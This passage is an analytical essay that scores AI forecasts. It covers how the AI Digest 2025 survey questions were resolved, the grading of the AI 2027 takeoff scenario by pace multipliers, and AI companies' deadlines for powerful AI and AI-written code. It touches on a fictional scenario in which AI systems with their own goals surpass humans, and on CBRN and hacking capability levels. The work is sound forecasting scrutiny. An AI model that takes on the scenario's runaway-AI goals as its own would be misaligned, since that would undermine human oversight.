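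The question was about December 2025, so the median forecast of $16 billion was too low whatever the baseline, but the outdated baseline makes the miss less surprising. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline that respondents saw. If they had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast $21.8 billion. The actual result was 1.9 times the median forecast, the product of a factor of 1.36 from the old baseline and a factor of 1.40 from faster growth than expected. By this calculation, the old baseline explains nearly half of the miss on a logarithmic scale.

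This assumes that people forecast by multiplying the figure they are given. Many respondents who explained their reasoning to the organisers expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the newer baseline would have given only $19.2 billion, so it attributes more of the error to the growth forecasts.

A second question would have separated the two errors: "By what factor will combined revenue in December 2025 exceed combined revenue in December 2024, using the best figures available in January 2026?" The answer wouldn't depend on whether the organisers' starting figure was correct. The original question also needed a rule for mergers, since xAI bought the social network X during the year and the organisers had to estimate how much of the merged company's revenue came from AI.

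Cybench had the same problem. Respondents read that the record was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about that result while the survey was running. The median forecast was a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny. The organisers could have asked people to send in any higher published score by a set date, such as 14 December, and released the forecasting form only after fixing the baseline on that date. This might have caught the 45% result.

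The question on public concern didn't make clear which months to count. Gallup asks Americans every month what the country's most important problem is. The result of 0.625% is an average over several polls, but the figure for December 2025 alone was 1%, according to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The group's forecast was too high in both cases, by 1.4 percentage points against the average and by 1 point against the December figure. Wording such as "the average of Gallup's monthly figures for September to December 2025" would have made the months clear.

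### The category that OpenAI abolished

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The 2023 version graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, and the survey questions used the grades from before safeguards were applied. OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025. By then it had reported Medium grades for cybersecurity and model autonomy, so those two questions were already settled. The new version dropped persuasion and replaced the CBRN category (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) with a narrower one for biological and chemical capabilities.

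In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the persuasion and CBRN questions would both resolve as "ambiguous". The final results annul only the persuasion question and resolve CBRN as "yes". Epoch AI defends the "yes" by arguing that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which included giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a CBRN threat. That reading is reasonable, but it reverses a published ruling and changes the group's score. With CBRN counted, the group's three median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Without CBRN, the average is 0.141.

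Annulling the persuasion question was also a choice. Respondents had to say whether OpenAI would report a model as High on persuasion by the end of the year. OpenAI did not, so a literal judge could have answered "no", which would have rewarded anyone who gave a low probability because they expected OpenAI to drop the category. Annulling the question in effect makes it conditional (will a model be graded High if OpenAI still grades persuasion?), and respondents needed to know beforehand which version they were answering.

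The missing clause could simply read, "If OpenAI stops grading a category, the question is void. If it renames or narrows the category, the closest successor counts." The second sentence would also have settled how to resolve the CBRN question.

### Partial runs and a revised result

The RE-Bench question was about the best score on "the original 7" tasks, but the result of 1.13 comes from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. The survey materials included an estimated maximum for each task, and the highest were 2.53 and 2.51. Gemini 3 Pro's average over all seven tasks would have been 0.81 if it had scored 0 on the two missing tasks, and 1.53 if it had scored 2.53 and 2.51 on them. Its seven-task average might therefore not have been so close to the forecast of 1.1. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had no RE-Bench result when the question was resolved and might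 have done better.

Requiring a full run would have excluded Gemini 3 Pro and left an older, probably lower score. A better rule would be, "If an evaluator omits a task, we will use the best published score on that task by any system." The question should also have said "best published score", which is different from the best score any existing system could achieve.

The Cybench run was also partial. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. The omission matters little, because the score on all 40 tasks would have been either 80% or 82.5%. A rule that counted omitted tasks as failures would have set the score at 80%.

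The organisers had the most trouble with OSWorld. XLANG, the group behind the benchmark, fixed more than 300 issues in it and relaunched it as OSWorld-Verified. A trader asked about this on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a market tied to the survey question. Lifland replied that he would resolve it on the original benchmark as best he could estimate. If the benchmark's creators couldn't supply a score, he would use his own estimate or annul the question. Converting between the versions was difficult because scores didn't all move in the same direction. Another comment on the market listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 26–28% on the original and about 36% on the new version, and an OpenAI agent at 36% on the original and about 31% on the new version.

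Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The revision doubled the group's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the record from below the human score to just above it. That score was 72.4%, the share of tasks completed by the computer-science students who tried them. On Manifold, where traders bet on ranges, those who chose 70–80% won, whereas those who chose 60–70% would have won under the first figure.

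To prevent this, the organisers could have written, "We will use the tasks as they stood on 30 November 2024. If nobody reports scores on that version after a relaunch, the last score reported on it stands. Our ruling on 31 January 2026 is final." The last score on an abandoned version may be months old, but respondents could have allowed for that.

### Wrong medians and poor calibration

A forecaster whose median is far from the result is not necessarily badly calibrated if the interval around it was wide enough. The published data are enough to judge the error in the group's medians, but are much less useful for judging calibration.

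Epoch AI reports that the share of 80% intervals containing the result ranged from 57.7% for revenue to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven numerical questions, about 702 of 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the result, close to the intended 80%.

This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because the 906 intervals were tested against only seven results, one for each question. If all the respondents had given identical intervals, each question would have shown either 0% or 100%, however well calibrated they were. The low figure for revenue could mean that people were overconfident, or only that revenue in one unusual year fell outside intervals of a sensible width. Fewer than half of the respondents gave an interval (149 of 380 on RE-Bench), and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

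Judging an individual's calibration would require that person's hits and misses across the questions, preferably over several years of surveys. The risk-level forecasts don't help much either. Three events with median probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% all happened. If the events were independent and the probabilities were right, all three would happen about 12% of the time, which isn't unusual enough to show that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

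### Ajeya Cotra's entry

Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, entered on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and came third. In a review of her entry on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, she writes that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, did fine on the risk levels, expected somewhat too much public concern and "completely bombed" the revenue question, where she had forecast about $17 billion. Since the group's median forecast was $16 billion, this mistake probably did little to lower her rank.

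At first she thought she had misread the question as asking about total revenue in 2025, which did turn out close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have produced her number by multiplying the baseline, which was an annualised figure, so the misreading couldn't explain the error. She suspects that the baseline was too low. Her multiple would have given about $23 billion if applied to the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion, and she would count that as only somewhat too low.

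This account shows how hard it is to tell from the number alone why a forecast missed. Her forecast almost exactly matched a different quantity, so without her memory of how she made it, the natural explanation would have been that she misread the question. Epoch AI looked for the same confusion in the 33 explanations other respondents gave for their revenue forecasts. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to tell.

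Cotra also notes that her errors were the reverse of the usual pattern, in which people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical usefulness. She felt she had made the usual mistake in earlier years, but couldn't check because she hadn't registered clear predictions then.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and adds "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Cotra separately published forecasts for 2026, including ten about specific tasks.

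Two of the new questions are worded to address problems from 2025. One is about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the survey specifies how to calculate the doubling time. If METR releases a new task set that is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, the organisers will use it. A clause like this would have helped with OSWorld, although somebody still has to decide what counts as "comparable".

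The other question uses a YouGov poll on whether the benefits of AI outweigh its drawbacks. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* defines net sentiment as the share of people who think the benefits are greater minus the share who think the drawbacks are. It also lists the poll wordings that count and specifies the latest US poll of 2026, so nobody has to choose which months to average.

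The window for both questions closes on 31 December 2026. In March, trading on Manifold implied about a 53% chance of a doubling time below four months, and in April about an 86% chance that more Americans would see net drawbacks than net benefits.

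## Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, three months after the AI Digest survey closed, a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a story that puts dates on the arrival of superhuman AI. Lifland was a co-author. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems get better at programming during 2025 and 2026 and begin to speed up its research. In early 2027 they automate coding. This starts a takeoff, in which AI systems build better ones, and by the end of that year they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task.

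AI 2027 gives dated numbers for computing power, company revenue and much else, so readers can check many of them early, but none has a probability. For example, the scenario had the leading company earning $18 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. How much we can learn about the authors' forecasting from this error depends on whether they meant the number as a median, a most likely value or a point on a deliberately fast path.

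### A likely year or a fast one

Lifland told Daniel Filan in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Basically everyone on the team thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year for the takeoff. This doesn't mean they thought a takeoff in 2027 was probable. A forecaster who gives 15% to 2027 and less to every other year has 2027 as their most likely year, but also thinks there is an 85% chance that the takeoff won't happen that year.

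Kokotajlo's median was around 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved later by the time they published. Moving the story's takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they kept the date. Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031. In a comment under *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about an 80% chance of slower progress. Slower progress can therefore hardly count as a miss for him.

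The details were even less likely. Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would have the particular goals they have in the story. He also explained why the team couldn't just write down the most likely event for each month. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any month, each month will most likely be normal. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, there is a 63% chance of at least one strange event.

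Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* splits the scenario into yes/no questions that traders bet on. At one point, traders gave a 70% chance to the leading company earning $45 billion in 2026, 48% to AI being able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, and 9% to the Chinese government nationalising AI research. If the three were independent, all of them would come true about 3% of the time. They probably aren't independent, but a scenario with many claims is still unlikely as a whole, even if each claim is reasonable.

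The authors published probabilities separately from the story. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Anyone could score that forecast the same way as the Metaculus snapshots, but the authors' own grading compares real events with the story's path.

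### From a test score to a new date

AI Futures Project published the first grading of AI 2027 in February 2026, covering events up to the end of 2025. The method is to write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. The group gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A pace of 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

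SWE-bench Verified, the test built from real software problems, is a simple example. The scenario started from a record of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If we divide the actual gain by the predicted one, we get:

pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19

We can also compare how long the scenario and actual progress took to reach the same score. At the end of 2025, nine months after the scenario began, the record was 80.9%. On a straight line from 72% to 85%, the scenario passed that score after about two months, so actual progress was 0.23 times as fast. The two answers are close.

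The result is more sensitive to the starting score. If the record in April 2025 had been 70% instead of 72%, the first calculation would have given 4.5 / 15, or 0.30. The test may also explain some of the shortfall, since all the models Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of its problems between them.

Other items were closer to the scenario's path or ahead of it. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had the leading company reaching that value in June. Computing power was mostly on pace, although AI Futures Project guessed that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The group was very unsure of this because companies reveal so little about training.

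The last step turns the average pace into a date. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) divide the time between April 2025 and the scenario's date by the pace, then add the result to April 2025. The scenario's takeoff begins 1.75 years after April 2025 and ends 2.75 years after. At a pace of 0.65, these become 2.7 and 4.2 years, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

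The authors adjusted this result because they expect the growth of computing power and research staff to slow down, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching the whole timeline by one factor assumes that if AI is slow to reach automated coding, it will also be slow to get from there to superintelligence. Lifland told Filan that both speeds depend on how much capability companies get from a given amount of computing power and research, so if the first stage needs more than expected, the second probably will too. This seems plausible, but it can't be checked with measurements from 2025.

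### Which average?

AI Futures Project calculated its headline figure of 65% by averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then averaging the category results. Depending on the details, this method gave between 58% and 66%. Without grouping by category, the 15 individual predictions give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The table applies the stretching formula to each figure, without the later adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff.

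| Pace | How it was calculated | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | The scenario as written | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | End of November 2028 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | Lowest category figure | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

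The choice of average therefore moves the end of the takeoff by about a year and a half. The authors preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they are more interested in what AI systems can do with computing power than in how much of it companies have. That is a good reason, because the direct average could hide slow progress in everything else. If the seven computing predictions had averaged 1, for example, the overall mean of 0.75 would imply an average of only about 0.53 for the other eight.

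However, they explained this choice in the same post as the results. They could have removed the doubt by writing in April 2025, for example, "we will average within categories first, and weight the categories equally". To their credit, the version they chose makes the scenario look less accurate than either alternative.

The score for METR's time horizon, here at an 80% success rate, depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the path on an erroneous graph they had shared with readers.

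The corrected curve is better for checking the model, because it shows what the model implied, but the published graph is better for judging what the authors told the public. Switching curves would change an average of five equally weighted items by almost 8 percentage points. The authors reported both figures, which lets readers choose, but a dated correction before the results came in would have been better.

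### How much was AI already speeding up research?

Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software progress in AI research, received the lowest grade and was probably the most important item. In the scenario, AI makes this progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year, and this speedup leads to the takeoff. In the February grading, uplift was moving at only about 17% of the predicted pace.

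This doesn't mean that uplift grew at 17% of the predicted speed, because the authors have since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. They lowered it because of a randomised trial, published by METR after the scenario was written, in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. By the revised estimates, uplift at the end of 2025 was about where the authors had originally thought it was at the start of the year.

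An invented example shows what this does to the multiplier. Suppose a scenario says that AI speeds up research by 20% in April and will do so by 38% in December. The authors later decide that the true figures were 5% and 23%. The speedup grew by 18 points, as predicted. But the grading starts from the original 20%, so only 3 of the 18 points count, and progress comes out at 17% of the predicted pace.

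In this example the forecast was wrong by a fixed delay. Progress was 15 points behind a line that rises 18 points in nine months, so it was seven and a half months late and would stay that late. Stretching the calendar to match a pace of 0.17 times the scenario's would instead move the start of the takeoff to mid-2035.

A reader commenting on the grading was surprised that uplift had scored so badly, since progress had felt faster than expected towards the end of 2025. The reader suspected that the available studies underestimate uplift, and noted that the takeoff forecast depends heavily on a quantity with very little data. AI Futures Project replied that the data were indeed poor and that the item had perhaps been graded "unfairly harshly. Arguably."

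I think the low grade is a fair judgement of the forecast, because the authors predicted a level of uplift by a certain date and, by their own estimates, AI fell well short of it. But the grade is a poor estimate of speed, and averaging it with the other multipliers treats it as one. Lifland and colleagues later said much the same, that reality was behind schedule on uplift but "pace" was a less natural way to describe it.

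The measurements still disagree widely. A later METR study found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4 times. These figures are for coding, while the scenario's are for AI software research as a whole, which also needs computing power and good ideas. Someone grading the scenario could reach very different results depending on which study they used.

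### The grades of July and August 2026

By July 2026, the authors' estimate had risen from about 65% to "more like 75%". In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which metrics they included and how they averaged them. As of 24 November, AI Futures Project had posted no newer grading.

If the February and August figures measured the same thing, they would imply that progress had sped up considerably. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the story. At 75%, the 16.5 months to mid-August 2026 covered 12.4 months of it. The first 7.5 months of 2026 would then have covered the 6.5-month difference, a pace of 87%.

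But the authors had changed the list of items. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also dropped the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal systems. Dropping old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to describe the present, but it can raise the average without any new progress. For example, four items with paces of 0.19, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 average 0.70, and without the first they average 0.87. Applying the August list to the end-of-2025 data would show how much of the rise was real.

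The largest miss in August was public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey used to measure it showed no progress, although the authors thought AI had clearly become more prominent over the year and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right. Gallup's question about the country's top problem also moved less than the AI Digest respondents expected. But if forecasters replace a measure only when it lowers their grades, those grades will rise over time, so the original measure has to stay in the record next to any new one.

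### Grading the story in words

Much of *AI 2027* is prose, and AI Futures Project judged most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. The organization acknowledged that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario came out. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the organization estimated the real lead among American companies at 0 to 2 months.

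Other passages were too vague to grade. In the scenario, companies "frequently" update their models. The authors counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project post took it to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave it a B or B minus. Kokotajlo replied that this kind of continual learning doesn't appear in the scenario until early 2027.

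Another commenter objected to the claim that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was "on track". The authors had cited OpenAI and Anthropic raising their official risk levels. But Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had said only that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level. Both were precautions, and the commenter argued that the underlying studies provided little evidence about whether AI could make a novice dangerous.

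A third reader asked how predictions about Agent-1, the AI system that OpenBrain has in late 2025, could be mostly correct if nothing like it existed yet. On the scenario's graph, Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, far beyond any real system at the time. But a description such as "great at helping with AI research" can fit a much weaker system than the one the authors had in mind.

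By August, the scenario had missed more clearly on China. Its mid-2026 section has the Chinese government bring the country's AI projects together and give them far more computing power. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they would probably have heard if this had happened. They had also predicted that the leading company would be secure against major criminal hacking groups and insiders, but judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was. The scenario's gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was close to the measured gap of about seven.

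### What a pace cannot test

A pace multiplier describes how fast things are moving, but it isn't a proper score, because there is no stated probability to grade. A forecaster who was 95% sure of the scenario and one who gave it 5% would both receive 0.65, so the multiplier can't show whether the authors were overconfident.

The grading method also doesn't define a failing result. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted speed, the takeoff moves to late 2027, and if it runs at 20%, the same formula moves it to the end of 2033. The authors' third step allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", in which case they wouldn't stretch the timeline. But they didn't say beforehand how slow progress would have to be, or how many events the scenario would have to get wrong, to count as veering off.

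Comparing the scenario with a forecast of no change gives a firmer test. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario's forecast was 10.5 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been only 2.5 points too low. On revenue, the scenario did much better than a forecast of no change, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only about $6.4 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2024.

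The multiplier shows whether the scenario was more accurate than a forecast of no change. If the predicted gain is 1 unit and the actual gain is m units, the scenario's error is the distance from m to 1, and the no-change forecast's error is the distance from m to 0. The scenario is closer whenever m is above 0.5. Reporting how many of the 15 predictions had a multiplier above 0.5 would be a test the scenario could fail, though a trend forecast would be harder to beat than a no-change forecast.

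The authors' main reply is that they never meant the scenario to be graded as a set of probabilities. A detailed path gives forecasters dozens of things to check in the first year, long before anyone can see whether a takeoff happens, and they then use the results to update their other models. The February post describes this approach as a complement to methods they already use. A detailed scenario is more informative than a bare median of 2027, which nobody could have checked by February 2026.

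Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, gave its grade little weight in his August forecast. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the "automated coder" in mid-2027. This is an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Extrapolating from his own estimates of coding uplift gives a later date. He put current uplift at 2 times, the level for an automated coder at 20 times, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028. The grade moved his overall forecast one month earlier, a small correction to the output of other models.

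The pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model's results depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Lifland told Filan that setting the shape of this time-horizon curve is among the model's biggest limitations.

The August update also contains forecasts that someone can score properly. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered both from his model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. But the authors now make all their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows it down and no automated coder appears by 2030, a scorer will have to decide whether the 60% still counts.

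AI 2027 offers to find a bet with anyone who disagrees about a forecast, and to pay $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A bet needs odds, which would supply the probabilities that the story lacks. A rival scenario with its own dated numbers would let readers compare the two scenarios' errors item by item.

### Signs of a takeoff in 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project listed what its authors would watch during the year. On the scenario's path, by the end of 2026:

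- AI makes software progress in AI research 1.9 times as fast.
- The leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.
- The best AI system has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, according to the original model, or about a year, according to the newer one.

They also planned to follow other benchmarks, for which the scenario contained no registered predictions. Values near the predicted levels would support a takeoff in 2027, and values far below them would count against it. The last item is hard to grade, because a horizon of two months would be well ahead of one path and far behind the other. A reader asked which of the two paths the authors were predicting.

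The comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) include a discussion of what would shorten their timelines.

They would move to much shorter timelines if METR's trend very obviously sped up with each doubling. A solid trend in coding uplift would be even better evidence. They also mentioned AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers.

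None of these signs is decisive, and the authors said so in advance. They expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. That is reasonable, but it also means that missing every target on the list wouldn't clearly refute the 2027 date.

They could have said how much each sign would change their forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff in 2027 a 10% chance, and thinks uplift has an 80% chance of reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026 if a takeoff is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. If uplift reaches 1.9, the forecaster's 10% should rise to 18%, and if it doesn't, it should fall to just under 4%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who had published similar ones in February 2026 could be held to them in January 2027.

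## Deadlines announced by AI companies

AI companies make forecasts too, and they hold most of the evidence on whether those forecasts come true. For example, only Anthropic can count how much of its code AI writes, and only OpenAI can see how often its researchers have to step in to help an AI system. Both companies also raise money from investors who care about these figures.

### The original words

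In March 2025, Anthropic sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the news post announcing the submission, Anthropic made a stronger claim, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this view to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

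Four days after the submission, Amodei described at a public event a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

OpenAI announced a goal for September 2026 in the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (October 2025). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by then. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by that date.

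| Forecast | Window | Soft edges | Probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Late 2026 to early 2027, or to the end of 2027 | "Early"; "emerge"; "could" or "expect" | None for this window | None named |
| AI writes 90% of code | 10 June to 10 September 2025 | Whose code, and what counts as code | None | None named |
| Research intern | By September 2026 | "Intern"; "meaningfully"; start or end of the month | "Plausible" | None named |

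At the same event, Amodei did give a probability for something close to powerful AI. He predicted models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years", with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". If he meant 75% within four years, a constant yearly chance would imply 50% within two years, by March 2027. But he was describing exponential progress, and someone who expects that might put the chance within two years much lower than 50%.

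### Making "powerful AI" testable

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, restated Anthropic's forecast so that evidence could refute it.

He began with the definition. Anthropic's submission describes a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a person does, works on its own for days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. Amodei's essay adds that millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt asked what work such a system could take over, and settled on three kinds:

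- AI research, with AI progressing at least about as fast as it does with human researchers.
- Nearly all the research that people could do remotely at any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields.
- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to do perhaps a quarter of that work in America at once.

He reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year but would accept any time in the first half. The forecast is clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of the three at the start of July 2027. A system that Anthropic keeps secret would count, though he expects strong public evidence to follow soon.

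Because of the word "any", the forecast would be neither clearly true nor clearly false if AI could run AI research by then but not do most office jobs. Greenblatt treats AI research as the minimum and thinks employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily. They probably could, but they have a stake in the result.

July 2027 is a long time to wait, so he looked for earlier signs. Apart from Amodei's remarks about code, he knew of no Anthropic predictions for early 2026, so he wrote some on the company's behalf by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had put it in June 2025. The scenario took another 27 months to reach something like powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast left 17 months, until March 2027, so the same progress had to happen in roughly 60% of the time.

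| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI does inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Does virtually all research engineering |
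| February 2027 | Not given here | Does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Not given here | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

A twofold speedup means AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work twice as fast, including in meetings.

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%, mainly because this timeline requires much faster progress than past trends. He expected AI in December 2026 to roughly match the timeline's milestones for March 2026, with a speedup of 1.75 times. If the June 2026 milestones were met on time, he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15%. This implies that those milestones are about 2.8 times as likely to be met if powerful AI is coming by early 2027 as if it isn't. He thought that if his own forecast for 2026 came true, Anthropic should admit its mistake and trust trends more.

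Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. They also assume smooth progress, so missing them wouldn't refute someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027.

The evidence on the June row is mixed. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) estimated that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66, assuming that it helps more with unimportant code than with important code. If "researchers" and "research engineers" are close enough to compare, that is much nearer to the "almost 3 times" in the table than to Greenblatt's 1.75 for December. But the estimate depends on how much code people produce, and METR warned that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and that some of the new code may be worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. Anthropic put the speedup of its research and development as a whole at "well short of" 2 times, which can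 also be true because that work depends on more than researchers' time.

### Scoring 6% against an unstated probability

Anthropic's forecast did not include a probability, so the three used to score it here are assumptions. Greenblatt assumed 50%, though he thought "expect" might mean more than that and "could" only about 25%. The table adds 80%, the top of the range Amodei gave for his longer window, as an example of a confident forecast.

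| Forecast | Brier if "yes" | Log penalty if "yes" | Brier if "no" | Log penalty if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 6% | 0.884 | 2.81 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Anthropic, if it meant 25% | 0.563 | 1.39 | 0.063 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic, if it meant 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic, if it meant 80% | 0.040 | 0.22 | 0.640 | 1.61 |

If Anthropic meant 50%, a "no" favours Greenblatt by 0.94 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds should move to 65% for Greenblatt's view. A "yes" favours Anthropic by 8.3 to 1 and should move the same reader to 89% for Anthropic's view. Greenblatt therefore has much more to lose, even though Anthropic's forecast sounds bolder, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens.

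A "no" favours Greenblatt by only 1.25 to 1 if Anthropic meant a 25% probability, but by 4.7 to 1 if it meant 80%. The company could cite the word "could" in its submission after a miss, or "expect" in its news post after a success. Greenblatt thinks one miss on a forecast made at 50% shouldn't change anyone's view much, but that the forecasters should still admit it was wrong.

### 90% of which code?

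Amodei's deadline for AI to write 90% of the code passed in September 2025. Whether he was right depends on whose code one counts, and four sources differ on this. The news site The Information took him to mean all code everywhere and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt assumed that Amodei meant code at Anthropic, which he considered the charitable reading. He drew on public statements and private conversations with employees. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports a claim by Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a company-wide figure.

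| Code counted | When | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Autumn 2025 | About 40% | The Information, quoting Claude |
| All code that reaches production | Autumn 2025 | 20 to 25% | The Information, quoting Claude |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | October 2025 | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
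| Cherny's own code | January 2026 | 100% | Nolan |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

The first two rows are weak evidence because a chatbot's summary of surveys isn't a measurement. The October figures for Anthropic are one outsider's estimates. But in every row about a whole company or the whole world, the share for merged or finished code was well below 90% when the window closed.

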